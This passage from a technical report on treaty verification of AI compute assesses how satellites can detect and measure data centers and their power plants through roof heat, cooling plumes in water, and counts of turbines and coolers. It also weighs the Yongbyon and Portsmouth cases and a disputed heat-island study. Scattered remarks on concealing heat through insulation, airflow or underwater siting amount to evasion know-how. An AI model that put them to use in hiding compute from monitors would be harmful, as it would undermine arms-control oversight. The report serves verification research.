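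For the diffusion plants, they looked at roofs instead. Two Landsat 5 images of Portsmouth show that its three process buildings were warmer than the surrounding ground. Bernstein had supplied both images and analyzed them in his own paper, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

Zhang and von Hippel had more trouble detecting smaller plants. In the thermal band of a 1989 Landsat 5 image, they could not make out the process building of the Lanzhou diffusion plant in China, which would have used about 86 MW at its final capacity. Either the plant was off or its roof, only half a pixel wide, was too faint for the sensor to detect. Because both explanations fit the image, a missing signal in a coarse image is weak evidence that a plant has stopped.

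For his study, Bernstein found about 200 Landsat images of Portsmouth from 1988 to 1998. He rejected those that were cloudy, corrupted or impossible to preview, which left 50, or about five a year. He analyzed two of these, one from February 1991, when the plant was making weapon-grade uranium, and one from March 1994, after it had switched to reactor fuel and shut down most of one building.

To predict how warm the roofs should be, he set the heat conducted up through the roof equal to the heat that the roof loses to the air and by radiation:

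*K*(*T*ᵢₙₜ − *T*ᵣₒₒf)/Δ*x* = *C*(*T*ᵣₒₒf − *T*ₐᵢᵣ) + *εσ*(*T*ᵣₒₒf⁴ − *T*ₐᵢᵣ⁴)

Here *K* is the conductivity of the roof (0.5 watts per meter per degree), Δ*x* is its thickness (0.1 meters) and *C* is the rate at which still air removes heat (10 watts per square meter per degree). Diffusion plants must stay hot to keep the gas from condensing, so he assumed 60 °C just below the ceiling. The calculated roof temperature is then 14 °C above the air temperature on a 4 °C day and 6 °C above it on a 35 °C day. With an 80 °C ceiling and freezing air outside, the difference reaches 20 °C.

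The roofs Bernstein measured were 11–12 °C warmer than the average for the whole scene in the breezy 1991 image, and 18–22 °C warmer in the calm 1994 image. He concluded that for most of the year, thermal images taken in clear weather could very likely show that a large diffusion plant was operating.

Bernstein's evidence for that is limited because he had no image of the plant switched off. The closest substitute was a building where 85–90% of the stages had shut down by 1994. Its roof was still nearly 18 °C warmer than the surroundings, and only 4 °C cooler than the roof of the busiest building. In 1991 the two roofs had differed by about half a degree, so the change was in the direction expected from a shutdown. But blurring from the supplier's image processing could account for about 2 °C of the change, and a small change in one roof's emissivity could account for another 2 or 3 °C. Bernstein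 could not tell whether he had detected the shutdown, and nobody could have told from these two images that the building was mostly idle.

He concluded that thermal images could not be a "robust stand-alone monitoring tool". The images could prompt an inspection, help inspectors prepare for one or reduce how often inspectors needed to visit. He also listed ways an owner could disguise the heat, such as adding insulation or changing the roof's emissivity.

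A data center would be harder to detect than Portsmouth from the heat of its roof alone. Servers need cool air, so the ceiling might be at 30 °C instead of 60 °C. On a 15 °C day, Bernstein's equation then gives a roof about 4 °C warmer than the air, compared with 11 °C for the hotter ceiling. Those figures assume an old, poorly insulated roof. Modern insulation passes perhaps a twentieth as much heat, which reduces the warming to a few tenths of a degree. The chips' heat leaves through the cooling equipment, so analysts have to look for it there.

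### Thermal images of data centers

Researchers have published few thermal satellite images of individual data centers. A poster from HAQAST, a NASA applied-science team, includes Landsat 8 data from the first half of 2022 in which a QTS data center in Atlanta is visibly warmer than the structures around it. But the work was exploratory, and the poster gives no temperatures and does not correct for sunlight. Landsat normally passes in mid-morning, when the sun has already begun to heat any large roof, so an empty warehouse might have looked similarly warm.

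SatVu's image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, is much more informative because it shows separate warm areas at the rooftop chillers, the transformers and the electrical yards. SatVu (2025) bases its claim that it can tell active parts of the site from dormant ones on these areas. Each 3.5-meter pixel covers about 12 square meters, so a large chiller fills two or three pixels and its cooler surroundings barely dilute its signal. A Landsat pixel covers more than 800 times that area.

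SatVu did not name the mine. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Rockdale is home to a 700 MW facility owned by Riot Platforms. If this is the mine in the image, the image is a fair stand-in for a large AI campus. The same article infers that HotSat-1 took the picture in 2023. If so, the image was about two years old when SatVu's December 2025 release presented it as "near-real-time activity".

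The release contains no temperatures and does not compare the image with records of the mine's electricity use, so readers can't check whether the cool sections were dormant, or whether the warm ones were running at full power or idling. SatVu makes a similar claim in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, which offers investors a way to detect when a data center goes live. That is plausible, because a chiller should stay close to air temperature until it is first switched on. A convincing test would compare a series of images with metered power at a site whose owner agreed to share the data.

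### The dispute over heat islands

If a data center warmed the land for kilometers around it, even a coarse sensor that images the whole world daily could help find it. In *The data heat island effect*, a March 2026 preprint, Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues claimed to have found warming on that scale. They combined land surface temperatures from NASA's MODIS instruments for 2004 to 2024, on a 500-meter grid, with a database of data center locations. To limit the influence of cities, they kept only the 8,472 sites outside dense urban areas. For each site, they compared the temperature after the data center opened with the average for the years before.

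On average, the land was 2.07 °C warmer after the opening, with warming at individual sites ranging from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. Warming still averaged 1 °C at 4.5 kilometers, and some remained at 10 kilometers. News outlets repeated the claim widely. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data centers are so hot their 'heat island' effect is raising temperatures*, cautioned that the work had not yet been peer reviewed.

The figures are far too large for the heat available. A circle with a radius of 10 kilometers covers 314 square kilometers, so a gigawatt spread evenly over it comes to about 3 watts per square meter. Even if the ground absorbed all of that and lost heat by radiation alone, at 6 watts per square meter per degree, it would warm by only about 0.5 °C. If it also lost heat to still air, at the rate in Bernstein's equation, it would warm by 0.2 °C. Wind would reduce the warming further, and most of the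 heat would never reach the ground.

Most of the sites that the preprint calls "AI hyperscalers" were also far smaller than a gigawatt. According to Uptime Institute (2026), a firm that certifies data centers, most are facilities of about 10–20 MW that predate the AI boom. If the land within 4.5 kilometers of such a data center were at least 1 °C warmer, it would radiate about 380 MW more, or roughly 19 to 38 times the power the data center uses.

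The study's method is a more likely explanation. Marinoni and colleagues did not compare the sites with similar places without data centers, so they could not separate the effect of the servers from that of clearing fields, paving roads and constructing other buildings nearby. Even the least affected site warmed by 0.3 °C, which is also odd because ordinary weather should have left some of the thousands of sites cooler than their own past average.

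In November 2026, *Environmental Research Letters* published a reply led by Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation. Harper (2026) summarizes it for the journal's publisher in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*. Jing's team used 13 years of thermal satellite images to compare 12 data centers near Tokyo with control sites, analyzing day and night separately.

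After the data centers opened, the land at their sites became 1.8–2.2 °C cooler by day because the roofs reflect more sunlight than the fields they replaced. At night, when waste heat should be easiest to see, the temperature directly over the buildings barely changed. Across clusters of data centers several kilometers wide, the night warming stayed below 0.3 °C. Nights did become warmer at sites in drier and more continental climates, but that warming began during construction, before any servers were running, and ordinary warehouses produced the same effect. The team calculated that the warming claimed in the preprint would take 6 to 43 times more heat than the facilities can release.

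The reply is much more convincing, because it has controls and agrees with the arithmetic. But it covers only 12 sites in one region. It would help if another group repeated the study, preferably around a gigawatt campus, which could warm its surroundings more than the Japanese sites did. Even so, 0.2 °C spread over hundreds of square kilometers would be very hard to separate from the effect of a wet week or a change of crop.

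The daytime cooling may be the more useful result for finding hidden sites. A data center with a reflective roof can look like a cool patch in a coarse morning image, so a search for warm patches could miss it. Roofs and surroundings probably did more than the servers to make the Atlanta building look warm and the Japanese ones look cool.

Almost all of the signal comes from the hot equipment rather than the surrounding land, which favors sharp images over coarse ones. Bernstein took ten pixels as a rough minimum for recognizing a working plant. The gigawatt cooling yard sketched earlier, about 4 hectares including the gaps, would fill only four pixels in a Landsat 8 image but more than 3,000 in one from HotSat-2. Landsat may well detect that something there is warm, but only the sharper image would show that the warmth comes from rows of coolers.

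### From warm equipment to megawatts

Even a perfect thermal image captures only a tiny part of a site's heat. In the same example, 21,000 square meters of equipment at 10 °C above its surroundings radiates about 1.3 MW more than it would if idle. That is roughly a thousandth of the gigawatt the site releases, and moving air carries off nearly all the rest. Portsmouth's roofs were a better guide to the plant's heat, but still a poor one. By Bernstein's figures, about 210 watts passed through each square meter of roof, while the plant used about 2,600 watts per square meter of building.

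To calculate a site's power from its surface temperature, an analyst would have to know how much air the fans move. Removing 1 GW of heat with air that warms by 10 °C takes about 100 tonnes of air a second. If the operator doubles the airflow, the air warms by only 5 °C and the equipment looks cooler, although the site releases just as much heat.

Satellites can estimate the heat output of gas flares. The HAQAST poster describes VIIRS Nightfire, which uses night-time infrared images to estimate the temperature, area and radiant heat of more than 20,000 sites. Because a flare is much hotter than the ground, comparing its signal at different wavelengths can separate the effect of its temperature from that of its area. A chiller only a few degrees warmer than the night air lacks this large temperature difference.

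Counting warm coolers is a cruder method but might work better. At 3.5-meter resolution, an analyst could multiply the number of warm coolers by the capacity of each, which was about 1.7 MW at Colossus 2. This gives an upper limit on the heat those coolers are removing. The actual load could be well below that limit, because fans use far less power at low speed, and operators often prefer to run all the coolers slowly rather than half of them fast. A half-empty data center might therefore look fully active, only slightly cooler.

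A treaty monitor could narrow the range by matching power meter readings from a few nights to images taken on those nights. Later images would then show large changes in power at that site, as long as the owner didn't alter the cooling equipment. Without meter readings, a rival state could probably test a claim that a site had shut down or that a new building had not yet opened, but not a claim that a site was running at 600 MW instead of 800.

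## Is heat released into water still visible?

A data center that cools itself with river water or seawater doesn't need the fans and coolers that stand out in thermal images of land sites. Whether a satellite can still detect its heat depends mainly on how much the water mixes. In a cooling pond or a sheltered bay, a gigawatt of heat can keep many square kilometers of surface a degree or more above its natural temperature. In the open sea, mixing can reduce the warming from the same heat to a tenth of a degree.

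Water has two advantages over land for detecting waste heat. Warm water tends to float, so much of its heat eventually escapes through the surface that the satellite observes. Emissivity is also nearly uniform across a stretch of open water, which removes most of the error in comparing a roof with a field.

### How much water a gigawatt warms

The heat that a flow of water carries away, in watts, is

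*P* = *ρcJ*Δ*T*

where *ρ* is the density of water (1,000 kilograms per cubic meter), *c* is its heat capacity (4,200 joules per kilogram per degree), *J* is the flow in cubic meters a second and Δ*T* is the temperature rise. Removing 1 GW with a 10 °C rise therefore takes about 24 cubic meters a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. A reactor-powered site that releases 3 GW would need about 71. If the operator pumps twice as much water, the rise halves, but the amount of heat entering the sea stays the same.

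Real plants pump water on this scale. The Kudankulam nuclear plant in southern India uses 75 cubic meters of seawater a second for each 1,000 MW unit, according to *Thermal discharge-induced seawater warming alters richness, community composition and interactions*. A unit of that size releases about 2 GW of waste heat, which would warm the water by a little over 6 °C.

### From the outlet to the air

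Water 10 °C warmer than its surroundings is about 0.2% less dense, enough to make it rise and spread out. *How Much Is Too Little to Detect Impacts?* reports that the warm layer at Brazil's Angra plant is about 2 meters deep. *Can resistant coral-Symbiodinium associations enable coral communities to survive climate change?* reports that warm water from a nuclear plant in Taiwan stays in the top 3 meters and has no effect below 7 meters.

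The layer then loses heat to the air through evaporation, contact and radiation. Zhang and von Hippel put the combined loss at 20–40 watts per square meter for each degree of excess temperature, depending on wind, temperature and humidity. At those rates, a layer 2.5 meters deep would take three to six days to lose about two-thirds of its excess heat. In that time, even a slow current of 10 centimeters a second would carry it 26 to 52 kilometers. In open water, mixing therefore usually cools the plume long before the air does.

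The rate of surface heat loss also limits how large a warm patch can be. If the surface loses 40 watts per square meter per degree, 1 GW can steadily keep at most 25 square kilometers at least 1 °C warmer. At 20 watts, the limit is 50 square kilometers. A larger patch would lose more heat than the site supplies. These areas correspond to 2,500–5,000 Landsat pixels. A patch only 0.1 °C warmer could cover 250–500 square kilometers, but an analyst would struggle to tell it from natural variation.

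Cooling ponds are smaller because they run hotter. For a pond that receives water at temperature *T*d, returns it to the plant at *T*i and would naturally be at *T*e, Zhang and von Hippel give the area needed as

*A* = *P* ln[(*T*d − *T*e)/(*T*i − *T*e)] / [*K*(*T*d − *T*i)]

where *K* is the surface loss. With temperatures of 35, 25 and 20 °C and a *K* of 30, this comes to 3.7 square kilometers per gigawatt, within the 2–8 that engineering handbooks give. The pond's surface would average about 9 °C above its natural temperature. A 3 GW site would need about 11 square kilometers of such water, roughly three times the area of the Abilene campus.

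### What a thermal sensor detects at sea

The thermal radiation that reaches a satellite from water comes from the top fraction of a millimeter, so a warm current that stays a few meters down has no direct effect on a thermal image. Evaporation usually keeps this skin a few tenths of a degree cooler than the water just below, while sunshine on a calm afternoon can make the top of the sea a degree or more warmer than the water beneath. Scientists who checked the Multispectral Thermal Imager (MTI), an American research satellite launched in 2000, therefore measured both the skin and the deeper water, according to *Ground Truth Collections at the MTI Core Sites*.

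Natural differences in temperature are a larger problem than the sensor's noise. Teague and colleagues take 0.3–0.5 °C as the typical variation in the steadier ocean basins, several times the smallest difference Landsat 8 can distinguish. Temperatures vary much more near coasts. At the Taiwanese plant, the outlet is 2–3 °C warmer than nearby water, but internal tides (waves beneath the surface) push up cold water and make the local temperature swing by 8–10 °C in a day.

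Water temperature near the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Massachusetts changed so sharply over short distances that scientists had to align MTI's images very precisely with the positions of six buoys. *Assessment of MTI Water Temperature Thermal Discharge Retrievals with Ground Truth* contrasts this with the open ocean, where temperature is relatively uniform. The places that hold heat best therefore tend to have the most confusing backgrounds. The open ocean has a simpler background, but the signal fades faster there.

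Averaging images can reveal a weak plume because a plume from a fixed outlet always starts in the same place, while fronts and eddies move. If natural variation is 0.4 °C and the images are independent, the average of 25 images has a random error of about 0.08 °C. With one clear Landsat image every 24 days, collecting them would take about 20 months. Tides would blur the average by pushing the plume back and forth, and a permanent natural feature such as a river mouth would also remain in it.

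### Plumes from known plants

Satellite images show Chernobyl both running and shut down, a comparison Bernstein lacked at Portsmouth. Landsat 5 recorded the plant's cooling pond on April 22, 1986, four days before the accident, and again on May 8, when all four reactors had stopped. *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification* (Zhang, 2000) reports that warm water covered more than 10 square kilometers of the pond during operation, and that the later image showed the flow had stopped. At full output, the reactors shed about 8 GW of heat, eight times as much as a gigawatt data center. The sensor had 120-meter pixels, so the warm area covered about 700 of them, and even an eighth of that area would have been easy to find.

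A surface discharge can be conspicuous in thermal images. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, two reactors of more than 2.5 GW each sent hot water through streams into a swamp. An aerial thermal image reproduced by Zhang and von Hippel shows streams about 4 kilometers long and more than half a square kilometer of water at least 5 °C warmer than the river.

Zhang and von Hippel also discuss two Landsat images of Lake Kyzyltash, beside a Soviet plutonium and tritium complex in the Urals. In 1987, the warmest part of the plume was 10 °C warmer than the rest of the lake. In 1993 it was 15 °C warmer, although the five plutonium reactors had reportedly closed by the end of 1990. Zhang and von Hippel attribute the 1993 plume to reactors making tritium, another ingredient of nuclear weapons. The images left little doubt that something was running, but the analysts needed other information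 to identify it.

Plumes in the sea can also extend a long way. Teague and colleagues cite a 2006 study that used satellite images to follow warm water for up to 100 kilometers from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant, which has a capacity of about 5,900 MW. A plant that size releases roughly 12 GW of heat, enough to keep 300–600 square kilometers 1 °C warmer. That area would be a strip 100 kilometers long and 3 to 6 kilometers wide, so the reported distance is plausible. But a gigawatt data center releases only a twelfth as much heat, and Younggwang discharges its water at the surface from one place.

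Researchers in China compared images from before and after power plants opened at Tianwan, Xiangshan Harbor and Yueqing Bay. Their paper, *Monitoring of thermal plume*, reports that the warming depended on the plants' capacity, the shape of the coast and the tide. But the water might have warmed without the plants, a weakness of before-and-after comparisons that also undermined the heat-island preprint. An analyst can partly correct for this by comparing water at the outlet with water a few kilometers along the coast at the same stage of the tide.

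MTI's images were detailed enough to follow water within a cooling system. At Pilgrim, they showed that warm discharge could drift back to the intake, which makes the plant less efficient. At Comanche Peak in Texas, the intake and discharge pipes are about 10 meters below the surface of a reservoir, and the images helped confirm that the water was cooling properly before the plant drew it in again.

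Jack Hills of Los Alamos National Laboratory explains in *Multispectral Thermal Imager Project* how such images could reveal a plant's output. If an analyst knows the flow and can measure the discharge before it mixes, the formula for *P* gives the heat directly. After mixing, the analyst has to add up the excess heat in the whole warm layer, whose thickness depends on how much the wind has stirred it. A satellite cannot measure the flow or the layer's thickness.

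Heat output is simpler to estimate for a closed pond. Once the pond reaches a steady temperature, nearly all the heat leaves through its surface, so the heat output is roughly the pond's area times its average excess temperature times the heat lost per unit area per degree. If 10 square kilometers average 3 °C above their natural temperature, the source is releasing 0.6–1.2 GW. Local weather data would narrow that range. This estimate is better than thermal images allow for air-cooled sites, but it is still approximate. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) similarly describes satellite estimates of reactor power as rough and possible only for some designs.

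### Yongbyon's river

Analysts have watched North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear center more closely than almost any other water-cooled site that inspectors cannot enter. Its older reactor produces about 25 MW of heat and makes plutonium for weapons. A newer light-water reactor next to it has a design output of 100 MW. Both discharge cooling water into the Kuryong River.

Ordinary images can show water coming out of a pipe but not whether it is warm. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington used thermal images from September to November 2021 to establish that the older reactor's discharge was warm, and concluded that the reactor was running. The evidence was even clearer the following winter, when, according to CSIS's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon*, there was a semicircle of open water around the outlet in an otherwise frozen river.

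Melting ice can reveal small amounts of heat without a thermal sensor. If all the heat from a gigawatt data center went into melting ice a meter thick, it would clear about 0.3 square kilometers a day. In practice, some of the heat would escape into the cold air first, but a hole in the ice that lasted all winter would still be conspicuous.

CSIS's *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery* later tested how reliable the thermal method was by comparing 29 sets of Landsat 8 and 9 images, from January 2022 to March 2024, with other evidence of when the reactors were running. It found strong thermal patterns over the reactors or the river in eight months. In seven other months the patterns were weak although at least one reactor was operating. In February 2023 it found no distinguishable pattern, even though other images had shown water discharging three days earlier. Landsat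 thus gave a clear sign of operation only about half the time. The river was clearly warmer downstream in just two months, December 2022 and December 2023.

CSIS stresses that it found no false positives, meaning strong patterns while the reactors were off. But it describes only three images taken during interruptions of the older reactor. Even if half of all such images gave a false alarm, there would be a one-in-eight chance of seeing none in three images. The analysts also identified a possible cause of false alarms in winter, when low water exposes rocks and sand that the sun warms.

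In *Assessing Yongbyon Reactor Operations Using Landsat Thermal Infrared Satellite Imagery*, a Korean team (Ha, Jeong and Koh, 2024) tried to measure how warm the newer reactor's discharge was. They averaged three pixels near the reactor's water intake and three near its outlet in each of five spring images. The outlet was 2.2–2.8 °C warmer than the intake on the two days with visible discharge and 0.5–1.4 °C warmer on the three days without. For one of those three days, the team had to infer the absence of discharge from nearby dates. With only five images, the two discharge days would have the largest temperature differences by chance one time in ten.

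The team put the possible error at 2.2 °C, which would make most of these differences meaningless. That estimate is probably too high, because they doubled the error of a single temperature reading, and the part caused by humid air largely cancels when neighboring pixels are compared. Warmth from the riverbank is a more serious concern, because the bank fills part of such large pixels.

*North Korea's Pursuit of an ELWR* (2024), from 38 North, a website that analyzes North Korea, used sharper thermal images, taken by SatVu from October to December 2023. A night image from December 6 shows warm water leaving the older reactor's outlet and drifting along the bank toward what may be the newer reactor's intake. The newer reactor released a warmer, larger plume, but its dome and turbine hall were barely warm. The analysts could not tell whether the reactor was running at low power or engineers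 were testing its cooling system with an external heater.

Lewis and Schmerler, in *North Korea's Experimental Light-Water Reactor (ELWR) is Possibly Operating*, counted 58 consecutive ordinary satellite images over 73 days that showed a large discharge from the newer reactor. A single image of warm water could reflect a brief test, but a discharge that lasts ten weeks much more likely means the reactor is in use.

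The river now provides better evidence of the older reactor's heat than the reactor's building does. Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon* (2026), by the remote-sensing analyst Bruce Songhak Chung, reports that the building has looked cold in Landsat images since a renovation in summer 2025. Chung thinks insulation is the most likely cause but does not know whether North Korea wanted to save energy or mislead satellites. In December 2025 the air was between −2 and −7 °C, and flowing fresh water cannot be much below 0 °C, so it proves little that the building was colder than the river, though Chung calls this abnormal. Melted snow and ice along the bank are better evidence, and they showed that warm water was still leaving both reactors. Insulation would not hide this sign, because it does not change how much heat the cooling water must remove.

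### Floating reactors and underwater data centers

The floating nuclear power plants and underwater data centers built so far are much smaller than a gigawatt. Russia's *Akademik Lomonosov*, a floating nuclear plant moored at the Arctic port of Pevek, has two reactors that together produce about 300 MW of heat and up to 70 MW of electricity, so supplying a gigawatt of electricity would take about 14 such vessels. The vessel would be a good test of thermal satellites because its location and power are public and sea ice surrounds it for much of the year.

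Underwater data centers are smaller still. Microsoft's Project Natick, a sealed capsule that operated off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, had a power of 240 kW, according to Teague and colleagues. A partly submerged data center near Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026, and its owner plans to expand it to 24 MW.

The table applies the surface-loss limit to these facilities, assuming that all the heat listed enters the water and reaches the surface.

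| Source of heat | Heat | Largest area it could keep 1 °C warmer | Landsat 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Natick | 0.24 MW | 0.006–0.012 km² | about 1 |
| Shanghai data center, May 2026 | 2.3 MW | 0.06–0.12 km² | 6–12 |
| Shanghai data center, as planned | 24 MW | 0.6–1.2 km² | 60–120 |
| Yongbyon's older reactor | 25 MW | 0.6–1.3 km² | 60–130 |
| *Akademik Lomonosov* | about 230 MW | 6–12 km² | 600–1,200 |
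| Gigawatt data center alone | 1 GW | 25–50 km² | 2,500–5,000 |
| Gigawatt data center and its reactors | 3 GW | 75–150 km² | 7,500–15,000 |
| Younggwang nuclear plant | about 12 GW | 300–600 km² | 30,000–60,000 |

Actual warm patches would usually be much smaller, because currents mix the heat into deeper water. Even if a thermal satellite failed to detect Natick or the present Shanghai site, it might still detect a gigawatt of waste heat.

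Teague and colleagues modeled an intermediate case, a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed drawing 150–200 MW. They calculate that in nearly still water, 150 MW would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C if the heat mixed through 35 meters of water, and by 2.4 °C if it stayed in a 10-meter layer. In the moving-water case they consider most favorable to detection, with a current of 0.17 meters a second, 200 MW would cause 0.3 °C of warming, which is within natural variation. Most coastal currents are faster, so the researchers expect thermal detection to fail outside shallow, calm water.

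A gigawatt cluster would be easier to detect. If it had the same power per hectare, its heat output would increase more than its width across the current. The water would then warm by about 1.8–6 °C if still, and by about 0.7 °C in the 0.17-meter-per-second current. Teague and colleagues' pessimism therefore applies less to a gigawatt, although a faster current would reduce the warming in proportion. Heat released below a layer of warmer, lighter water might also never reach the surface.

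They also doubt that HotSat-2 would help, because measuring sea temperature accurately requires two bands near 11 and 12 micrometers, which the satellite lacks. That accuracy matters when the difference is only a few tenths of a degree. Near a strong outlet, however, an analyst only needs to see that one patch of water is much warmer than the next, and SatVu's Yongbyon images show that its cameras can detect such a contrast.

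### A gigawatt in a bay and in the open sea

In a shallow bay of 20 square kilometers with an average depth of 5 meters, 1 GW of heat would keep the surface 1.3–2.5 °C above its natural temperature if no water left the bay, depending on how quickly the surface loses heat. At a mid-range rate of heat loss, the warming would fall from 1.7 to about 0.9 °C if tides replaced a tenth of the water each day. With the same tides, reactors releasing 3 GW of heat would warm the bay by nearly 3 °C, and the water near the outlet would be warmer still.

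Landsat should be able to detect such a plume on most clear passes. The sensors that map sea temperature daily have coarser pixels, about a kilometer across, but around 20 of them would still fall on the bay. An analyst could search a long coastline for warm patches that appeared in recent years. The search would also turn up ordinary coastal power stations, so the analyst would need a list of those to rule them out.

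Suppose a floating site in the open sea releases 1 GW of heat at the surface into a current of half a meter per second. By the time the plume is 3 meters deep and 160 meters wide, it is only 1 °C warmer than the surrounding sea. If it spreads to 10 meters deep and 500 meters wide, it is about 0.1 °C warmer. A Landsat image of the right spot could show the first part of the plume as a streak one or two pixels wide, and HotSat-2 could show it in much more detail. But Landsat mostly images land and coasts, and the streak would add less than 0.2 °C to a kilometer-wide pixel from a daily ocean sensor.

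Thermal images could help an analyst watch a known site in the open sea but would be a poor way to find one. A vessel or platform large enough to carry a gigawatt of computers would probably be easier to find by radar than by the warm water it releases.

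## What images show of turbines, reactors and cooling equipment

A floating site that warms the sea by only a tenth of a degree still needs a hull large enough to carry its machinery, and ordinary satellite photographs can show both. The sharpest commercial cameras resolve detail more than ten times finer in visible light than HotSat-2 does in thermal infrared, so an analyst can count individual turbines and cooling units. The count gives the most power the site could produce or use. It is a much weaker guide to what the site is using now, because most of this equipment looks the same on or off.

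### Recognizing the power plant

A trailer-mounted gas turbine is fairly easy to recognize from above. At Colossus, xAI's first data center in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists identified the turbines by their round exhaust stacks, the square gray air filters next to the stacks and a mushroom-shaped fitting beyond each filter. The turbines stand in rows and face the same way. Backup diesel generators are thinner boxes lined up along the walls of the data hall. Telling these machines apart requires images with a resolution of about 50 centimeters or better.

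Turbines differ so much in size that counting them gives only a rough idea of a plant's output. Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* gives a total of 422 MW for the 35 turbines at Colossus in spring 2025. Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* gives nearly 500 MW for 27 truck-mounted turbines that xAI later brought to Southaven for Colossus 2. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* reported eight turbines of another type in Mississippi, and Soha's *Cái khó ló cái khôn* says that each can produce up to 50 MW. The table compares these machines with those in the permits for Stargate Frontier and the permanent Southaven plant.

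| Machines | Total capacity | Average per machine | Number needed for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 gas piston engines, Stargate Frontier | 2,582 MW | 4 MW | 240 |
| 35 turbines, Colossus | 422 MW | 12 MW | 83 |
| 27 truck-mounted turbines, Southaven | nearly 500 MW | 18 MW | about 55 |
| 41 permanent turbines, Southaven | 1,200 MW | 29 MW | 34 |
| 8 converted jet engines, Mississippi | up to 400 MW | 50 MW | 20 |

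An analyst who counted 40 machines without identifying the model could only estimate their total capacity as between about 170 MW and 2 GW. Measuring the stacks and air filters would narrow that range, because a more powerful machine of the same type has to move more air.

The fuel supply can also help identify a gas-fired plant. A buried pipeline leaves a cleared strip of land, often wide enough to see in Sentinel-2 images, and ends at a small yard of valves and meters. A gas-fired plant without a pipeline needs large tanks for liquefied gas and a place for ships or trucks to unload.

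A large reactor usually has a concrete containment building with a domed roof some 40 to 50 meters across, or four to five Sentinel-2 pixels. It stands beside a long turbine hall and either cooling towers or channels leading to open water. But some reactors have no dome. Those at Chernobyl stood in rectangular buildings, and a small modular reactor could fit below ground or inside an ordinary-looking hall. The cooling system would then be the better clue, especially if the plant had no coal pile, fuel tanks or gas yard to suggest that it burned fossil fuel.

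The World Resources Institute's *A Methodology to Estimate Water Demand for Thermal Power Plants* tested how well free satellite images reveal a plant's cooling technology and fuel. On 200 American plants, the method's identifications were correct 90% of the time for cooling technology and 89% for fuel. Nobody had tried to disguise those plants, and the researchers knew beforehand that each was a power plant.

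Solar power is by far the easiest power source to see. A solar farm in a sunny place has a capacity factor (average output as a share of maximum output) of about 25%, so averaging 1 GW takes about 4 GW of panels. At 2 hectares per megawatt, the panels cover 80 square kilometers, a little less than the rough figure of 100 given earlier. That is a square about 9 kilometers on a side. The site would fill 800,000 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image and about 80 even in an image with kilometer-wide pixels. Panel area and local weather data also give a reasonable estimate of average output, which a count of turbines does not.

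To run at night, the same site would need perhaps 15 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of storage. Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026) reports that the news site Canary Media counted 720 Tesla battery containers at Colossus 2 in a satellite image taken on July 11, 2026. Neither Tesla nor SpaceXAI has confirmed the number or published the system's specifications. If each container stores about 4 megawatt-hours, as Tesla's recent models do, the total is 2.9 GWh, enough to supply a gigawatt for just under three hours. A solar-powered site would need about five times as many containers.

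### From cooling fans to megawatts

For the data center itself, Epoch AI estimates power from the cooling equipment, because direct information about power is often scarce. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the steps:

1. Analysts identify the type of cooling. Wet cooling towers are large blocks with a few big fans, while air-cooled chillers look like shipping containers with many small fans, 24 on each unit at Abilene.
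2. They count the units and the fans, then measure the width of the fans and the floor area of each unit. Pixels of 30 centimeters or less help here, because coarser images blur the small fans together.
3. They estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using relationships that Epoch AI found in the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
4. They convert the total to electrical power with two formulas:

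IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the coolers must also remove. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of total power capacity to IT power capacity. Epoch AI usually assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

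One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit provides a check because it lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry counts every 3 gallons a minute as one "ton" of cooling-tower capacity, equal to 4,396 watts, so the permit implies

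144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW,

which is within 1% of the estimate. Cooling capacity should lie somewhere between the IT power and the total facility power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, that puts the building's IT power at 175–210 MW and its total power at 210–250 MW.

The close match is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it looks, because the permit gives the towers' nominal capacity, not the heat they remove on any particular day. Epoch AI also tuned its model using its reference data, so agreement with those cases is only partly an independent test.

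Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. It obtained the true capacity in two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. Where it could only compare the model with another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's result was 77–118% of that estimate.

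Misidentifying the cooling type can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first applied its model for wet cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW. It caught the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size. An error that only doubled the estimate would be harder to notice.

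The method also needs equipment that a satellite can see. One of Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter. At a site cooled by river water or seawater, the analyst would have to rely on the water intake and the power plant instead.

Epoch AI therefore compares several kinds of evidence where it can. Figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total power for each building at Abilene, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Some of those figures were the company's own, which the operator of a secret site would not publish.

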